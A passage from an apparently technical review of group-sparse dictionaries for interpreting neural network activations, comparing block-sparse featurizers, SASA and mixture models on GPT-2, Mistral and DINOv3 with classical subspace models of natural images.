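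Dilution makes it harder to reassemble a feature from its units. Directions on opposite sides of a ring have a cosine similarity of −1, and two perpendicular directions that span a plane have a similarity of 0, so clustering by cosine similarity can miss both pairs. In a test with three units each for colours, weekdays and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity did not recover the three groups. Better results came from how often units are active together and from an Ising model, which estimates a coupling Jᵢⱼ for each pair of units from their on–off states sᵢ = ±1:

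p(**s**) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The terms hᵢ account for how often each unit is active, so the couplings describe direct relations between units. Couplings are mostly positive for captured manifolds, whose units are active together, and negative for shattered ones, whose units exclude one another. Both positive and negative couplings reveal a group, but dilution mixes them. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as a workaround.

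### Manifolds and the size of the dictionary

If a common manifold can absorb many units, a larger SAE might keep dividing it instead of finding rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as an allocation problem. The i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and its loss falls as n^−β when it has n units. In the best allocation, one more unit brings the same gain for every feature already found, so each of these features gets units in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/(1+β).

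The number of features found grows in proportion to the number of units N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many units yield only five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with small β and all others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features.

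Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on two unknown exponents. Michaud and colleagues suggest α might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly firing rates fall from the most active units to the least active in trained SAEs. But this estimate doesn't settle the question, because by their own formula the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative.

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial manifolds. On spheres of fixed radius in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly as units were added, up to at least 10,000, with β around 0.05. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about 2d units, one for each direction along each of the d axes. They consider this case more realistic because the strength of real features varies, as in the cones that Engels and colleagues found.

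The encoder probably explains why the plateau seems to conflict with the L1 result, which holds at any sufficiently large radius. An SAE unit becomes active when a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold, so the range of angles it covers depends on the radius. A unit that responds within 20° of its direction at radius 1 responds within 62° at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. So it can't select a narrow slice of a feature at every strength, whereas the L1 result assumes the best coefficients for each input.

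The evidence from trained SAEs is mixed. If thousands of units divided up one low-dimensional manifold, many output directions would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such directions in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one of these SAEs, every nearly parallel pair they examined included a unit that was never active. An SAE for the image network Inception-v1 had many more such directions, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

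## Group-sparse dictionaries for activations

A dictionary whose units are groups of directions can represent a whole ring with one unit. At about the same time in 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi proposed subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA) for language models, and *Structuring Sparsity*, by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, proposed block-sparse featurizers, mainly for image models. Both methods use group sparsity, also called block sparsity, and select whole groups by their norm.

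### A penalty on the number of active groups

Fel and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each feature that is present. Each manifold lies in a subspace with a small number of dimensions, b. If the rows of D_g are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of feature g, the model is

**x** = Σ **z**_g D_g + noise, summed over the active groups

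where **z**_g contains the b coefficients of group g. Recovering the features means finding out which groups are active and where each one lies on its manifold. Only the first task calls for sparsity.

To derive a penalty, Fel and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior. Each group is zero with probability 1 − π. Otherwise its coefficients are spread evenly over a ball of radius R and volume V. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the most probable code minimises

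½ ‖**x** − Σ **z**_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active groups),  with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

The position inside the ball doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty for activating a group is higher when features are rare, and it increases with b because V is proportional to R^b. For example, suppose π = 0.01, σ = 1, R = 10 and the groups are at right angles to one another. Activating a group then lowers the error term by half the group's squared norm, so it lowers the total objective if the norm exceeds √(2λ). This threshold is 3.9 for one dimension, 4.5 for two and 5.6 for four.

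We shouldn't take these values literally, because λ depends on the unit of length, much as the most probable code in complex-valued sparse coding depended on the coordinates. This happens because the formula compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density. If we use a unit 100 times larger (R = 0.1 and σ = 0.01), the threshold for two dimensions falls from 4.5 to 1.5 times the noise. Fel and colleagues don't compute λ from this formula. The derivation mainly explains why the penalty should count groups instead of coefficients.

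### Three versions of the encoder

Finding the best set of groups is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Fel and colleagues therefore approximate it in a single pass, in three ways:

| Version | Coefficients before selection | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Freely learned linear encoder | Keep the k groups with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | Projections onto the group's own output directions, times one learned scale | Keep the k groups with the largest norms |
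| Group lasso | Freely learned linear encoder | Shrink every norm by a learned threshold |

In the Grassmannian version, the directions in each group are perpendicular unit vectors. They gradually lose this property during training, so the algorithm restores it every 20 steps.

The group lasso version multiplies each group by 1 − θ/‖**z**_g‖, or by zero if this factor is negative. Training also penalizes the sum of the group norms, as in ISA. With a threshold θ of 1, the coefficients (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2). Their norm falls from 5 to 4, but their angle stays at 53°. Subtracting 1 from each coefficient separately would give (2, 3) and change the angle to 56°, which would move the point along its manifold.

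All of the versions allow negative coefficients. If coefficients had to be nonnegative, a group with two perpendicular directions could reach only a quarter of its plane. A companion article by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, reports that allowing negative coefficients mattered in every version, and that group sparsity itself mattered more than the choice of version.

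### Reading a group

The norm of a group indicates how strongly its feature is present, much like the activation of an SAE unit. The coefficients also give a position on the feature's manifold, but their axes are arbitrary, as in ISA. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to the group's contributions **z**_g D_g from all inputs on which it is active. For an image, they display the first three components as red, green and blue, so that the colour of each patch shows its position on the manifold. If the points form an even ring, the first two components have equal variance, so their axes are also arbitrary, but the ring is still visible.

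The norm doesn't always separate presence from position. If a feature fills a disc around the origin, its norm is close to zero near the centre, even though the feature is fully present. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the sun, and found a group in the image model DINOv3 whose norm followed the amount of sunlight on the object. The group responded in the same way to all twelve. Here the norm measures a property of the scene that varies by degree.

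### A penalty on the dimension of a group

SASA computes a group's coefficients with an encoder matrix E_g, keeps the s groups with the largest norms and rebuilds the activation with the decoder matrices D_g. Training minimises the squared error plus

λ Σ ‖D_g E_g‖\*

The product D_g E_g maps an activation to the group's contribution. Its nuclear norm, marked by the star, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much the map scales its input along each singular direction. A group that exactly reproduces a two-dimensional feature has two singular values of 1, so its nuclear norm is 2. Using a third direction would raise the penalty, so training should keep that direction only if it reduces the error enough to offset the increase.

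The penalty also discourages two groups from sharing a feature's inputs. Suppose a feature has variance 1 in each of its dimensions and λ is 0.2. If one group handles all the inputs, the best singular values for its map are 0.9 and the loss is 0.19 per dimension. If two groups each handle half of the inputs, with the same spread in every direction, the best singular values are 0.8 and the loss rises to 0.36 per dimension, because the penalty counts both maps. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that using one group is optimal for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, if only one group can be active and λ is not too large. Their proof does not cover activations that contain several features.

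However, two groups can also divide a feature by dimension, which the penalty doesn't prevent. Two groups that each reproduce two dimensions of a four-dimensional feature have the same total nuclear norm as one group that reproduces all four.

In an experiment with known features and groups of ten directions, the penalty lowered the effective dimension of groups from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. The penalty therefore helps, but a learned group's dimension still isn't a reliable measure of its feature's dimension.

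### Why a mixture is not a sum

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also describe activations with subspaces, but they assign each activation to one region instead of adding up several features. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, assumes that an activation arises in two steps. The model first draws a region c, and then computes

**x** = **μ**_c + W_c **z** + noise

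where **μ**_c is the centre of the region, W_c contains ten directions of variation around it, and **z** contains ten Gaussian coefficients. For a given activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced it. The reconstruction is the average of the regions' own reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose two features contribute perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b**, so the activation is **a** + **b**. If each feature has its own region, the mixture can only produce w**a** + (1 − w)**b**. The best choice, w = ½, halves both contributions and leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained. A weight of ½ also represents uncertainty about which feature is present, when in fact both are. A mixture could instead have a region for every combination of features, but with four of 128 features present at a time, it would need about 10.7 million regions,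 whereas an additive dictionary needs only 128 groups.

A mixture can still be useful for language models. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of up to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered one word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. Steering the models towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE features in most settings, typically by a factor of about two. However, the mixtures also divided broad concepts, such as emotions, among several neighbouring regions.

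SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026, is closer to a group-sparse dictionary. It passes an activation through many small sub-networks called experts, each with a low-dimensional bottleneck, and keeps the experts with the largest bottleneck norms. Several experts can contribute to one reconstruction. Unlike the block-sparse versions, SMixAE first shrinks negative values in the encoder and selects experts across a whole batch of inputs.

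### Recovering known features

Fel and colleagues compared these methods on artificial activations with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were lines, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and rolled-up sheets. All 128 features would need about 237 dimensions if they didn't overlap. Each activation was the sum of four features, without noise. For each feature, Fel and colleagues found the group whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, and measured R², the share of variance in the feature's contribution that this group reproduced. For the ordinary SAE, they allowed as many units as the feature had dimensions.

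| Method | Mean R² | Mean R² after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the true active subspaces | 0.99 | |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The changes to SMixAE were to allow negative coefficients and to select groups separately for each input. Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's learned subspaces but summed their contributions. The large gain suggests the mixture had found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way.

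This test relies on the same assumptions as the block-sparse model, so it shows that the training works when those assumptions hold. It can't show whether real activations are sums of manifolds. Fel and colleagues also reported each method's results at the best setting found in a search.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently tested the Grassmannian version on the same kind of data, with 256 groups of three directions. They also tried two methods that group the units of an already trained SAE.

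| Method | Mean R², independent features | Mean R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single units | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, units grouped after training | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The advantage over grouping afterwards was modest when features occurred independently and larger when some features tended to occur together. Such correlations can mislead methods that group units by how often they are active together.

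Some features were still split between groups, however. Across ten training runs, reaching an R² above 0.8 for a feature took one or two groups, and sometimes even eight were not enough. Every feature fitted into a single group in at least one run, so none was impossible to learn. When two groups shared a feature, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it, a kind of split that the nuclear norm does not penalise. Changing the number of groups didn't help, and allowing eight active groups instead of four split every feature.

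Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a different selection rule, which goes through the groups from largest norm to smallest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already accepted. If the overlap between two groups later passes a higher threshold, the group that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. With correlated features, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

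They also found the opposite problem, with up to three unrelated linear features in one group. Once a group is active, using more of its directions doesn't reduce group sparsity, so group sparsity alone doesn't keep unrelated features apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to solve this by mixing groups of one, two and three directions, but large groups were selected too often because they had larger norms. Correcting for size favoured small groups too much, and two other selection rules also failed.

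### Groups in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. All the dictionaries had 24,576 directions and about 120 active coefficients per input. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active at a time. The table compares SASA with the best SAE on each measure.

| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
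| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from an explanation | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first measure compares the model's next-token predictions when it runs on reconstructed activations with its predictions on the original ones. Setting the activations to zero scores 0 per cent. SASA falls 1.3 percentage points short of a perfect score and the best SAE falls 0.3 short, so grouping clearly lowers the score.

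Absorption occurs when a feature is present but its main units are weak or inactive and other units represent it. For example, a unit for weekdays might be inactive on "Tuesday" because another unit represents that day. The first-letter test identifies units that indicate a word's first letter. The family test covers ten families of words, such as months, colours and countries, and treats each SASA group as one unit.

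For member prediction, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the units that best detected a family and trained a linear classifier to tell its members apart. The classifier used at most six coefficients, from either one SASA group or up to six SAE units. With up to 24 coefficients, the gap narrowed, with SASA scoring 94.8 per cent and the best SAE 86.7 per cent. The SAEs therefore contain much of the same information, spread over more units.

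For the last measure, a language model writes an explanation of a unit from examples and then uses that explanation to predict when the unit is active. SASA groups may score lower because a group that covers many related values is harder to describe in one explanation.

One SASA group responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. The group is probably a mixture in Engels and colleagues' sense, rather than one irreducible feature, because a word is usually either a weekday or a month. It is still convenient for detecting expressions of time.

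SASA's advantage also depends on the number of active groups. The next table gives mean absorption for the same dictionary size.

| Active coefficients | Active SASA groups | First letters, best SAE | First letters, SASA | Families, best SAE | Families, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 32.0% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 20 | 21.7% | 11.3% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| 240 | 40 | 23.1% | 21.5% | 54.3% | 45.7% |

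With twice as many directions and 240 active coefficients, the difference on families disappeared (58.1 versus 58.6 per cent). Jerpelea and Ananthram likewise found more splitting when they allowed more active groups. A likely reason is that the selection rule always activates the full number of groups, even if an input contains fewer features.

SASA was also trained with normalised activations and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, while the SAEs used neither, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of grouping. Comparing SASA dictionaries with each other isolates it better. Reducing the group size from six to two, while keeping 120 active coefficients, raised family absorption from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent.

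### Steering Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether a group affects a language model's output. They trained SASA on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 4,096 groups of eight directions. They chose the group whose norm best detected the names of months, and did the same for weekdays. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The class meets on Monday", followed by the same sentence without its last word. They removed the part of the activation at "Monday" that lay in the group's subspace, and measured the total probability of all weekday names as the next word.

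| Intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the selected group's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the second-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove the group for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random subspace of eight dimensions | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subtract a random vector of the same length | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The controls rule out the size of the change as the explanation. The remaining probability of over 40 per cent suggests that the model also represents this information elsewhere.

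In the reverse test, Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the group's average contribution for months or weekdays. Adding it at twice its normal strength raised the probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent and of weekday names from 5.0 to 80.1 per cent. No control vector raised either probability above 11.3 per cent.

These tests support the claim that the group detects months or weekdays, but they don't test the geometry within the group. The measure sums over all the names, so it doesn't show whether different positions in the group lead to different months. The added vector is also a single direction, which an ordinary dictionary could contain, and the experiment didn't include an SAE for comparison.

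### The length of a description

Another way to compare dictionaries is to count the bits needed to transmit an activation. To specify which k of G units are active, we need log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of possible sets. For the main GPT-2 comparison, this gives

- log₂ C(4,096, 20) ≈ 179 bits for 20 groups of six directions
- log₂ C(24,576, 120) ≈ 1,089 bits for 120 single directions.

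Both codes have 120 coefficients, but the first uses only one index for every six coefficients. With 179 bits, we could specify only about 15 single directions.

This calculation leaves out the coefficient values, the reconstruction error and the dictionary. It also treats all sets of units as equally likely. If certain SAE units are often active together, a better code could shorten their indices.

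The omissions can reverse the result. In dictionaries with 12,288 directions, a TopK SAE with 30 active units preserved GPT-2's predictions about as well as SASA with 20 active groups of six (98.7 against 98.5 per cent). Identifying the active units takes about 300 bits for the SAE, and identifying the active groups takes about 159 for SASA, but SASA has 90 more coefficients to store. If each coefficient takes more than about 1.6 bits, the SAE has the shorter description.

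For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues counted all four parts:

total = indices + coefficients + remaining error + dictionary/N

The dictionary needs to be sent only once, so each of the N activations accounts for 1/N of its bits. A coefficient with variance v takes about ½ log₂(v/δ) bits, where δ is the tolerated squared error, so a coefficient whose variance is 16 times the tolerated error takes 2 bits. Larger groups reduce the remaining error but add coefficients, and the best group size balances the two.

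To decide how much error to tolerate, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured the effect on three tasks. Performance at classifying images and marking out objects hardly dropped until the error reached 20 per cent of the variance, but for estimating depth the error had to stay at or below about 10 per cent. They then trained 96 configurations of each version, with groups of 1 to 32 directions.

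At 20 per cent error, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per group for the Grassmannian version and one to three for the vanilla version, so in the vanilla version single directions were sometimes as good as any larger group. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust the general direction of the result more than any particular size. The SAE and the group dictionary have the same number of units and active units in these comparisons, so a dictionary with groups of three has three times as many directions and active coefficients as the SAE. The description length accounts for both, but a comparison with the best SAE of any size would be more informative.

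Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the groups use. One measure, the stable rank, is 1 if a group's coefficients vary along only one direction, and b if they vary equally along all b of its directions. Its average levelled off near 3, even for groups of 16 directions, so they concluded that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional. But this figure depends on the measure and the method. The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By another of their measures, the effective rank, groups of 16 used about ten dimensions in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, and about three in the group lasso version.

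### Groups in image models

Single groups detected image classes in DINOv3 better than single SAE units did. However, Fel and colleagues fitted the best direction inside the group for each class, which isn't possible with a single unit. The maps of where groups were active were also smoother, about five times so for groups of four with 64 active groups.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained groups of three on the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, and found groups for colour, position and orientation in artificial images. But most features were spread over several groups, and they had to remove many groups at once to see a concept's effect on the output. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, a follow-up from November 2026, addresses this problem by using objects in the images to guide the learning of groups.

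Researchers have also tried group dictionaries on other kinds of model. In SDXL, an image generator, Fel and colleagues changed the shape of generated pretzels by moving the activation through a group for pretzels. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to models that control robots. Fel and colleagues suspect that groups alone don't correctly describe activations for language and video, which also depend on earlier activations.

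The most detailed example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Cammarata and co-workers had described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and Gorton later used an SAE to find units for orientations that the neurons had missed. Fel and colleagues found a single group of 16 directions that was active for all orientations. They showed the network artificial curves at every angle θ and split the group's contribution into Fourier modes, which are patterns that repeat once, twice or more often per full turn:

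**m**(θ) = Σ (**u**_n cos nθ + **v**_n sin nθ)

The first three modes accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second mode is the same for a curve and the same curve turned by 180°, which could explain why some of the network's neurons respond to both.

Any closed path has Fourier modes, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could have produced the higher ones. They replaced everything except the first mode with random noise of equal strength and passed the result through the same group. The second and third modes then each had only 0.04 per cent of the variance. In the network's response before any dictionary, the first three modes had 44, 26 and 17 per cent. The higher modes therefore come from the network.

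However, they don't show that the network represents curves as one feature. If many neurons have tuning curves of the same narrow shape, centred on different orientations, their joint activity also traces a closed path with several Fourier modes. The narrower the tuning, the more variance falls in the higher modes. The group and the separate curve detectors can therefore describe the same activity.

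The example also shows how much the group size matters. Each Fourier mode needs two dimensions, so a group of four could hold only the first two modes, which account for about 77 per cent of the variance if the modes lie in perpendicular planes. The group sizes that gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3 would probably have split this family of curves over several groups.

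## What the image models and the activation dictionaries share, and where they differ

Fel and colleagues call block sparsity the modern, learned form of a classical idea in visual neuroscience, and cite ISA as an earlier model that learned such groups from images. The two methods have closely related objectives, but they differ in what the norm of a group measures, where points lie inside the group and what the coefficients are for. Results about photographs therefore don't automatically carry over to activations.

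### From group norms to a count of groups

ISA has as many filters as dimensions and no noise, so the filters determine the coefficients of every patch, and the penalty affects only which filters the algorithm learns. Now make the dictionary overcomplete and add Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

**x** = Σ **s**ₖDₖ + noise

Here **s**ₖ contains the coefficients of group k, and the rows of Dₖ are its directions. Many sets of coefficients now fit the same input, so the penalty also has to choose among them. The most probable code maximises the sum of two log probabilities. Up to constants, the noise contributes −‖**x** − Σ **s**ₖDₖ‖²/(2σ²) and the ISA density contributes −α Σ eₖ, where eₖ is the norm of **s**ₖ. Multiplying the sum by −σ² gives a quantity to minimise:

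½ ‖**x** − Σ **s**ₖDₖ‖² + ασ² Σ eₖ

This is the group lasso, which Yuan and Lin described in 2006 for regression with grouped variables. With groups of two, it is also the single-frame objective of Cadieu and Olshausen, up to a constant factor, so image modellers were already using it to learn overcomplete dictionaries in 2008. The group lasso version of block-sparse featurizers has the same objective, but its encoder takes only one step of an algorithm that would normally repeat until it reached the best code.

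The ISA density has no separate state for an absent feature. Suppose that each group is exactly zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise has the density C exp(−αeₖ). Each active group then adds a fixed cost, and the objective becomes

½ ‖**x** − Σ **s**ₖDₖ‖² + ασ² Σ eₖ + μ × (number of active groups),  with μ = σ² log((1 − π)/(πC))

If the density of active groups is flat over a ball of volume V, then α = 0 and C = 1/V, which leaves only the penalty on the number of active groups, with the same weight that Fel and colleagues derived. If the density instead falls exponentially with the norm, both the count penalty and the group lasso penalty remain. Fel and colleagues remark that such a density gives the group lasso exactly, but this is true only without the spike at zero.

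The group lasso and the penalty that counts active groups give different norms. Suppose a group's directions are perpendicular and of unit length, and the input's projection onto them has length 10. With ασ² = 1, the group lasso gives a norm of 9, while the counting penalty gives 10 if the group is active. Both penalties can give norms of exactly zero, even though such a norm has probability zero under the ISA density. A zero in the code therefore doesn't show that the data contain a separate "absent" state.

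The error term also weights directions differently. Image modellers usually whiten their data, so an error counts equally in every direction. Fel and colleagues only rescale the activations to a standard average length, which gives high-variance directions more influence on the dictionary. Activations can be whitened too. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes ordinary ICA on centred and whitened activations of language models, and reports that the resulting directions partly agree with those of SAEs. It uses single directions, so it doesn't test whether ISA would find useful groups in the same data.

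The table summarises the differences between the two lines of work.

| | Image models | Activation dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of a group | Contrast of a pattern | Presence of a concept, sometimes its degree |
| Points inside a group | Densest at the centre, at all angles | A ring, clusters or another shape, sometimes with an empty centre |
| Source of the second dimension | Usually a shift of the pattern | Often a relation learned from data |
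| Position inside the group | Discarded by the energy model, kept by complex-valued coding | Kept |
| Main evidence | Likelihood, resemblance to neurons | Description length, interventions, agreement with labels |

### Contrast and presence

In an image model, doubling a photograph's contrast doubles every group norm but leaves the scene unchanged. The norm therefore measures contrast, and small values are common. In an activation dictionary, a group that the encoder doesn't select has a norm of zero, and researchers treat a non-zero norm as a sign that the concept is present. This suits concepts such as weekdays, since a word either names a weekday or doesn't.

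However, the norm can also vary while the concept is present, as in the cones that Engels and colleagues found. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found a group that tracks the amount of cast shadow, in addition to the group for sunlight. Sunlight and cast shadow both vary by degree, as contrast does.

### A ring that switches on and off

The difference is easier to measure within a group. Cadieu and Olshausen based their model on the observation that pairs of neighbouring coefficients have a circular distribution that peaks at the centre. Under the ISA density for a pair, 35 per cent of norms are less than half their root-mean-square value, compared with none on a ring of fixed radius.

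Energy correlation can't always distinguish these shapes. To see why, take a ring of radius 1 that is active with probability p:

s₁ = g cos θ,  s₂ = g sin θ

Here g is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and θ is evenly distributed and independent of g. Each energy has mean p/2. The product of the energies has mean p/8, because cos²θ sin²θ averages 1/8 around the circle. Therefore

cov(s₁², s₂²) = p/8 − p²/4

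The covariance is positive if p is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. We can split it into two parts:

- **Switching between active and inactive inputs** contributes p(1 − p)/4, because both energies average one half when the ring is active and are zero otherwise.
- **Variation among active inputs** contributes −p/8, because one energy rises by as much as the other falls.

The positive part thus comes entirely from switching. In image models, the energies can be positively correlated even if the feature is always active, because the two coefficients share a varying amplitude. For a circular pair with amplitude r, the covariance among active inputs is E[r⁴]/8 − (E[r²])²/4, which is positive only if the ratio E[r⁴]/(E[r²])² exceeds 2. This ratio is 3.33 for the ISA density and 1 for the ring. It is only 1.29 for a cone whose radius is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and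 1.5, so moderate variation in intensity does not give the ring the positive covariance of an image feature.

For rare features, however, these differences almost disappear from the overall correlation. If a feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, the energy correlation is 0.329 for the ring and 0.332 for a pair with the ISA density. Michaud and colleagues assume that every feature is rare in their model of activations, so we would have to leave out the inactive inputs to see the shape.

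The calculation also assumes that coefficients can be negative. An SAE with nonnegative units needs four units to cover the same two axes. Units on perpendicular axes have an energy covariance of p/32 − p²/16. Units at opposite ends of one axis are never active together, so their covariance is −p²/16. With p = 0.01, this negative covariance is 49 times smaller in magnitude than the positive one and would be easy to miss. Opposite ends of a ring are therefore linked mainly through the units between them, which helps to explain why Bhalla and colleagues had to consider both positive and negative couplings when they grouped SAE units.

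### Reading the shape inside a group

Because the penalties depend only on the norm, they don't describe the shape of the points inside a group. This matters less for images, where all phases are about equally common, so a grating with a random phase is still plausible. On the weekday ring, however, a random angle usually gives a point between two days, where Gupta and colleagues found few real activations.

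Fel and colleagues therefore add a second step when they steer the image generator SDXL. They fit a Kohonen map, a grid of points that spreads over the data, to the activations inside one group. They set the group's contribution to each grid point in turn and generate an image for each. For groups related to hats, men and coffee, nearby grid points gave similar images, although the grid's two axes had no clear meaning. This grid lies inside a single subspace, whereas Kohonen's earlier network had a subspace at each grid position.

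### Shifts, symmetries and learned relations

We know before training any model that a grating needs two coefficients, because it can shift. Films provide further evidence, since successive frames show the same pattern at successive phases. In activations, the second dimension often does not come from movement. For example, one DINOv3 group covers both cabbages and cauliflowers. When Fel and colleagues synthesised images for points along a path through this group, leafy structure gradually changed into florets, which no movement of the camera or the vegetable would cause.

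But a learned relation can follow the same mathematics as a shift. Karkada and colleagues derived the month circle from a symmetry that has a counterpart in natural images, where the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the displacement between them. Both symmetries produce principal components in sine and cosine pairs, which is also why those of image patches spread over the whole patch.

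The month circle also depends on words other than the names of the months. In word-embedding models, the circle survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two month names, as long as the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. They explain that many other words vary with the time of year, so the symmetry reflects a variable that affects much of the vocabulary.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this theory to other symmetries. One test uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. If transposition and inversion didn't change how often chords occur together, 19 numbers would determine the whole co-occurrence table. These 19 numbers explain 82 per cent of the variation in the actual table. The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, which match the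 learned embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

Their second example concerns stars and other celestial objects, whose positions lie on a sphere. Symmetry under rotation in three dimensions predicts separate subspaces of three, five and seven dimensions. Storan and colleagues found this pattern in the activations of five out of seven language models. A dictionary with groups of three could hold the smallest subspace in one group, but a star's position would still be spread over 15 dimensions. The pairs of complex-valued sparse coding fit cyclic symmetries, such as that of the months, but not this one. There may be no single group size that suits every concept, even when the data have a clear symmetry.

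Text has no close equivalent of a film. A sentence can mention Monday and then Friday, or no other day, so we can't expect a weekday's phase to advance steadily from word to word. Researchers have to create gradual changes themselves. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations of Llama-3.1-8B step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values of a concept. The model's outputs changed smoothly when it had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe a temperature. This is evidence that the order of the points affects later layers, although for weekdays the smoothness depends on the layer.

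### What the coefficients are for

The energy model of a complex cell discards the phase, but an activation dictionary has to keep the position inside a group. The norm of a weekday group doesn't determine which day the text mentions, so we couldn't use the norm alone to rebuild the activation or change Monday to Friday. Fel and colleagues similarly distinguish between representing a property and being invariant to it.

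Some image models keep the position inside a group, however. The linear part of ISA keeps every coefficient and can rebuild the whitened patch exactly. Hyvärinen and Hoyer ignore the direction only when they compare the norm with a complex cell. Cadieu and Olshausen's model also keeps the phase. In 2008 they noted that nobody knew whether or how primary visual cortex represents phase, and suggested looking for cells that behave like the model's phase units.

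### Different tests of success

Likelihood and description length are closely related. An outcome of probability q takes −log₂ q bits under the best possible code, so a model with a higher likelihood also gives a shorter description. In practice, the two differ mainly in what researchers include in the total.

This difference affects the best group size. In ISA, the total number of coefficients stays the same when the groups get larger. In the comparisons by Fel and colleagues, every added dimension gives each active group another coefficient to transmit. The finding that likelihood favoured relatively large groups for photographs therefore does not contradict the finding that description length favoured small groups for DINOv3. Fel and colleagues note that their average of about three dimensions per group lies within the range that older models assumed. This agreement is weak support for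 either result, because Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose groups of four by hand.

Image modellers also compared their groups with recorded neurons, which played no part in training. This makes the comparison an independent check, but a model can resemble a neuron without using the same mechanism. Researchers who study artificial networks can test the mechanism more directly by changing a group's contribution and measuring the effect on the output. Good compression is not enough to establish the mechanism, since a dictionary may compress activations well even if the network never uses its groups as units.

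A third test, agreement with human categories, has no close counterpart in work on small image patches. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of objects in photographs to initialise and train groups on DINOv3. Language models that were not told the training method then assessed whether each group's strongest responses shared a specific object type, part or material. The coherence score was 93 per cent for guided groups and 68 per cent for ordinary block-sparse groups that also received object labels during training but lacked the special initialisation and adaptive weighting.

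Chang and Krutsylo also withheld some categories from the guidance. For these, one selected group detected the object in 66 per cent of the image crops that contained it, compared with 59 per cent for the ordinary groups, both with a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent. The smaller gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from the labels. A group that matches a human category is useful for interpretation, but the match doesn't prove that the network represents the category as one feature.

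### How far the continuity goes

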